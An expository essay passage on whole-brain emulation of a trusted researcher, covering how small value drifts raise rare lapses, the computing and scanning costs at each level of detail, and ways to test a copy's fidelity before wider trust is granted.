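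| Constant shift in the copy | Mistake that requires a drop of 3 | Mistake that requires a drop of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the researcher) | 1 day in 740 | 1 day in 31,600 |
| 0.1 | 1 day in 540 | 1 day in 20,800 |
| 0.5 | 1 day in 160 | 1 day in 4,300 |
| 1 | 1 day in 44 | 1 day in 740 |

A shift of one standard deviation is well within her normal range, and on most days nobody would notice it. But it makes the first kind of mistake about 17 times as common and the rarer kind about 43 times as common. These figures assume a bell curve, which may describe extreme days badly, but for any curve of this shape, the same shift multiplies rarer lapses more. If the rare lapse is approving a dangerous experiment, the copy could fail in the cases where her colleagues most wanted someone like her.

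The standard therefore needs two limits. A single decision by the copy may differ from the researcher's usual decision by as much as her own decisions do. For as long as the copy runs, its average decision in each kind of situation must stay much closer to hers, perhaps within a tenth of a standard deviation. In the table, a shift of that size raises the rarer risk by about half. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the copy is allowed to decide.

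The stricter limit is hard to check. To know the researcher's average to within a tenth of a standard deviation with 95% confidence, a tester would need about

(1.96 / 0.1)² ≈ 384

independent measurements. If each had to come from a different day, that would mean more than a year of daily tests for every kind of situation measured separately. The copy's average is easier to find, because a tester can restart it as often as necessary.

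### What each level costs

Builders need to know how much detail is enough because, by Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, nobody can run an emulation at the finest level. Their figures for running a human emulation in real time are rough, and each could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

| Level | What the builder must know about the brain | Memory, in terabytes | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
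| 3. Populations | 10¹³ connections between groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking network | 10¹⁵ connections between single neurons | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Electrical properties of 10¹⁵ compartments | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | About 100 substances in each of 10¹⁶ compartments | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteome | About 1,000 proteins and other substances in each | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
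| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in each compartment the proteins are | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |
| 10. Single molecules | Type, position and velocity of 10²⁵ molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

For comparison, Zanichelli and colleagues credit the supercomputer El Capitan with about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and 5,400 terabytes of fast memory. In theory, it is fast enough for level 4 but has only about two thirds of the memory needed. Level 5 would take almost 6,000 such machines. In practice, moving data between processors often limits such simulations before arithmetic does. Level 10 is out of reach. Simulations that follow atoms usually cover billionths of a second or less, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for long enough to be useful.

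The jump from level 5 to level 6 may be smaller than it looks. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure assumes that the model updates 10¹⁸ concentrations 10,000 times a second, with 1,000 operations each time:

10¹⁸ × 10⁴ × 10³ = 10²⁵.

Fast neurotransmitters may need such frequent updates, but much of the chemistry that controls learning changes over seconds or hours. If one update a second were enough for the slow substances, the same calculation would give 10²¹, only a tenth of the computation level 5 needs. Adding update rules might therefore take relatively little extra computing. Finding out what the rules are and measuring the quantities they depend on is harder.

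Scanning a brain is slow and expensive even if it captures only the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimeters. A human brain is about 2,400 times as large, so imaging one at the same rate would take about 192,000 microscope-years. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million and checking the traced neurons by hand another $7 to $21 billion. The cost of checking is falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one AI system that reportedly increases the speed of checking 84-fold.

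Even a level 4 emulation would need more than a picture of the wiring. Many synapses are "silent" because their membranes lack AMPA receptors, and Sandberg and Bostrom point out that silent synapses look the same as active ones under an electron microscope. The builder would have to label at least those receptors. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary light can resolve its details, can preserve labels for particular proteins. But the builder has to choose which proteins to label in advance. Once the brain is gone, nobody can go back to label another protein that turns out to affect learning.

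### Tests before and after the scan

As with an imitator, the most direct test is to compare the copy's answers with the researcher's own. But scanning at this resolution destroys the brain, so she must give her answers before the scan. Linssen and Koene propose large batteries of tests. They measure fidelity by how closely the copy's results match the original person's, not by how good the results are. For example, a dyslexic person's copy should be dyslexic too. Most of their examples concern abilities such as memory, planning and language, though they also mention social and prosocial behavior. The researcher would also need tests in which honesty was against her interests.

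Linssen and Koene suggest testing the copy immediately after the scan, under controlled conditions. Leaving a biological body behind could change anyone's desires and goals, and an early test would separate errors in the model from the effects of the new life. This is sensible, but a test on the first day mostly checks the forward dynamics, and the copy with the slowly falling threshold would pass it easily. ZAPBench, one of the field's most advanced benchmarks, has the same limit. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it gives a model ten seconds of activity from a young zebrafish's brain and scores its prediction of the next 30 seconds.

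Long runs would reveal faulty update rules, but the copy will have changed after a year, as the researcher would have if she had lived, and no one can observe what she would have become for comparison. A tester could instead compare the copy's changes with those of living people who had similar experiences, or ask her in advance which changes of mind she would regard as growth and which as corruption. Neither method can reliably detect a modest drift in one person.

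Stress tests can make a short trial more informative. Before the scan, the researcher could take the test battery after a sleepless night, under a tight deadline and on a prescribed dose of a common drug such as citalopram. The tester would then put the copy under the same conditions and check whether its answers shift in the same direction and by about the same amount. A model could match her rested behavior by luck or careful tuning, but it is less likely to match her response to citalopram unless its serotonin system works somewhat like hers. There are still far too many possible conditions to test them all.

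Another approach needs no living original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest building a very detailed model as a "gold standard" and simplifying it until noticeable differences appear. To apply this to values, a tester could run the detailed model and a simpler one many times each through the same simulated month. If the two models' answers to a set of dilemmas differ no more often than answers from two runs of the detailed model, the omitted detail probably doesn't matter to those dilemmas over that month. This test can't show whether details missing from both models matter, and at present it is feasible only for small circuits or small brains.

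Researchers should therefore start with animals. According to MxSchons GmbH's *Press & Media*, which summarizes the findings of Zanichelli and colleagues, emulating animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, is within reach. Using animals also solves part of the comparison problem, because experimenters can emulate dozens of them and keep dozens of similar ones alive. If both groups learn what to seek and avoid over the following weeks, and their preferences vary in the same way, the update rules are probably about right for that species. Experimenters could then introduce deliberate errors, starting small, to find out how large they must be before preferences change. A virtual fly without plasticity can't be tested this way because it can't learn.

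Impressive behavior alone is weak evidence that an emulation is faithful. After a new map of the male fly's nervous system was released in 2026, enthusiasts published videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations whose source he could locate didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly in one music game had been trained so heavily on a single track that it couldn't play others, so a good test of an emulated animal would include tracks it wasn't trained on.

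Success in flies, mice and monkeys could show which processes control lasting preferences in general. But no animal withholds an opinion for lack of evidence as the researcher does, so concluding that the same amount of detail is enough for human scruples would be an extrapolation until someone tested a human copy.

### What a perfect copy would inherit

A copy that passed every test and really did match the researcher would deserve as much trust as she does, which may be less than people hope. If she underestimates how long reviews take, so will the copy. If she has always been too lenient with former students and nobody has noticed, the copy will be too lenient as well. A builder who corrected these faults might improve the reviews, but would then need a reason other than her record to trust the corrected copy.

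Her colleagues' trust also has limits that nobody needed to state while she was alive. They trust her to review papers in her field, at a human pace, among people who can argue with her and would notice if she changed. They have never seen her hold great power, live without a body, or discover that her employer can switch her off. She might stay honest in those conditions, but twenty years of reviews are weak evidence that she would, and even a perfect copy would come with no better evidence. The institute could reasonably let the copy review papers from the first week, with a colleague checking a sample of its work, and have it earn any wider authority as a new member of staff would.
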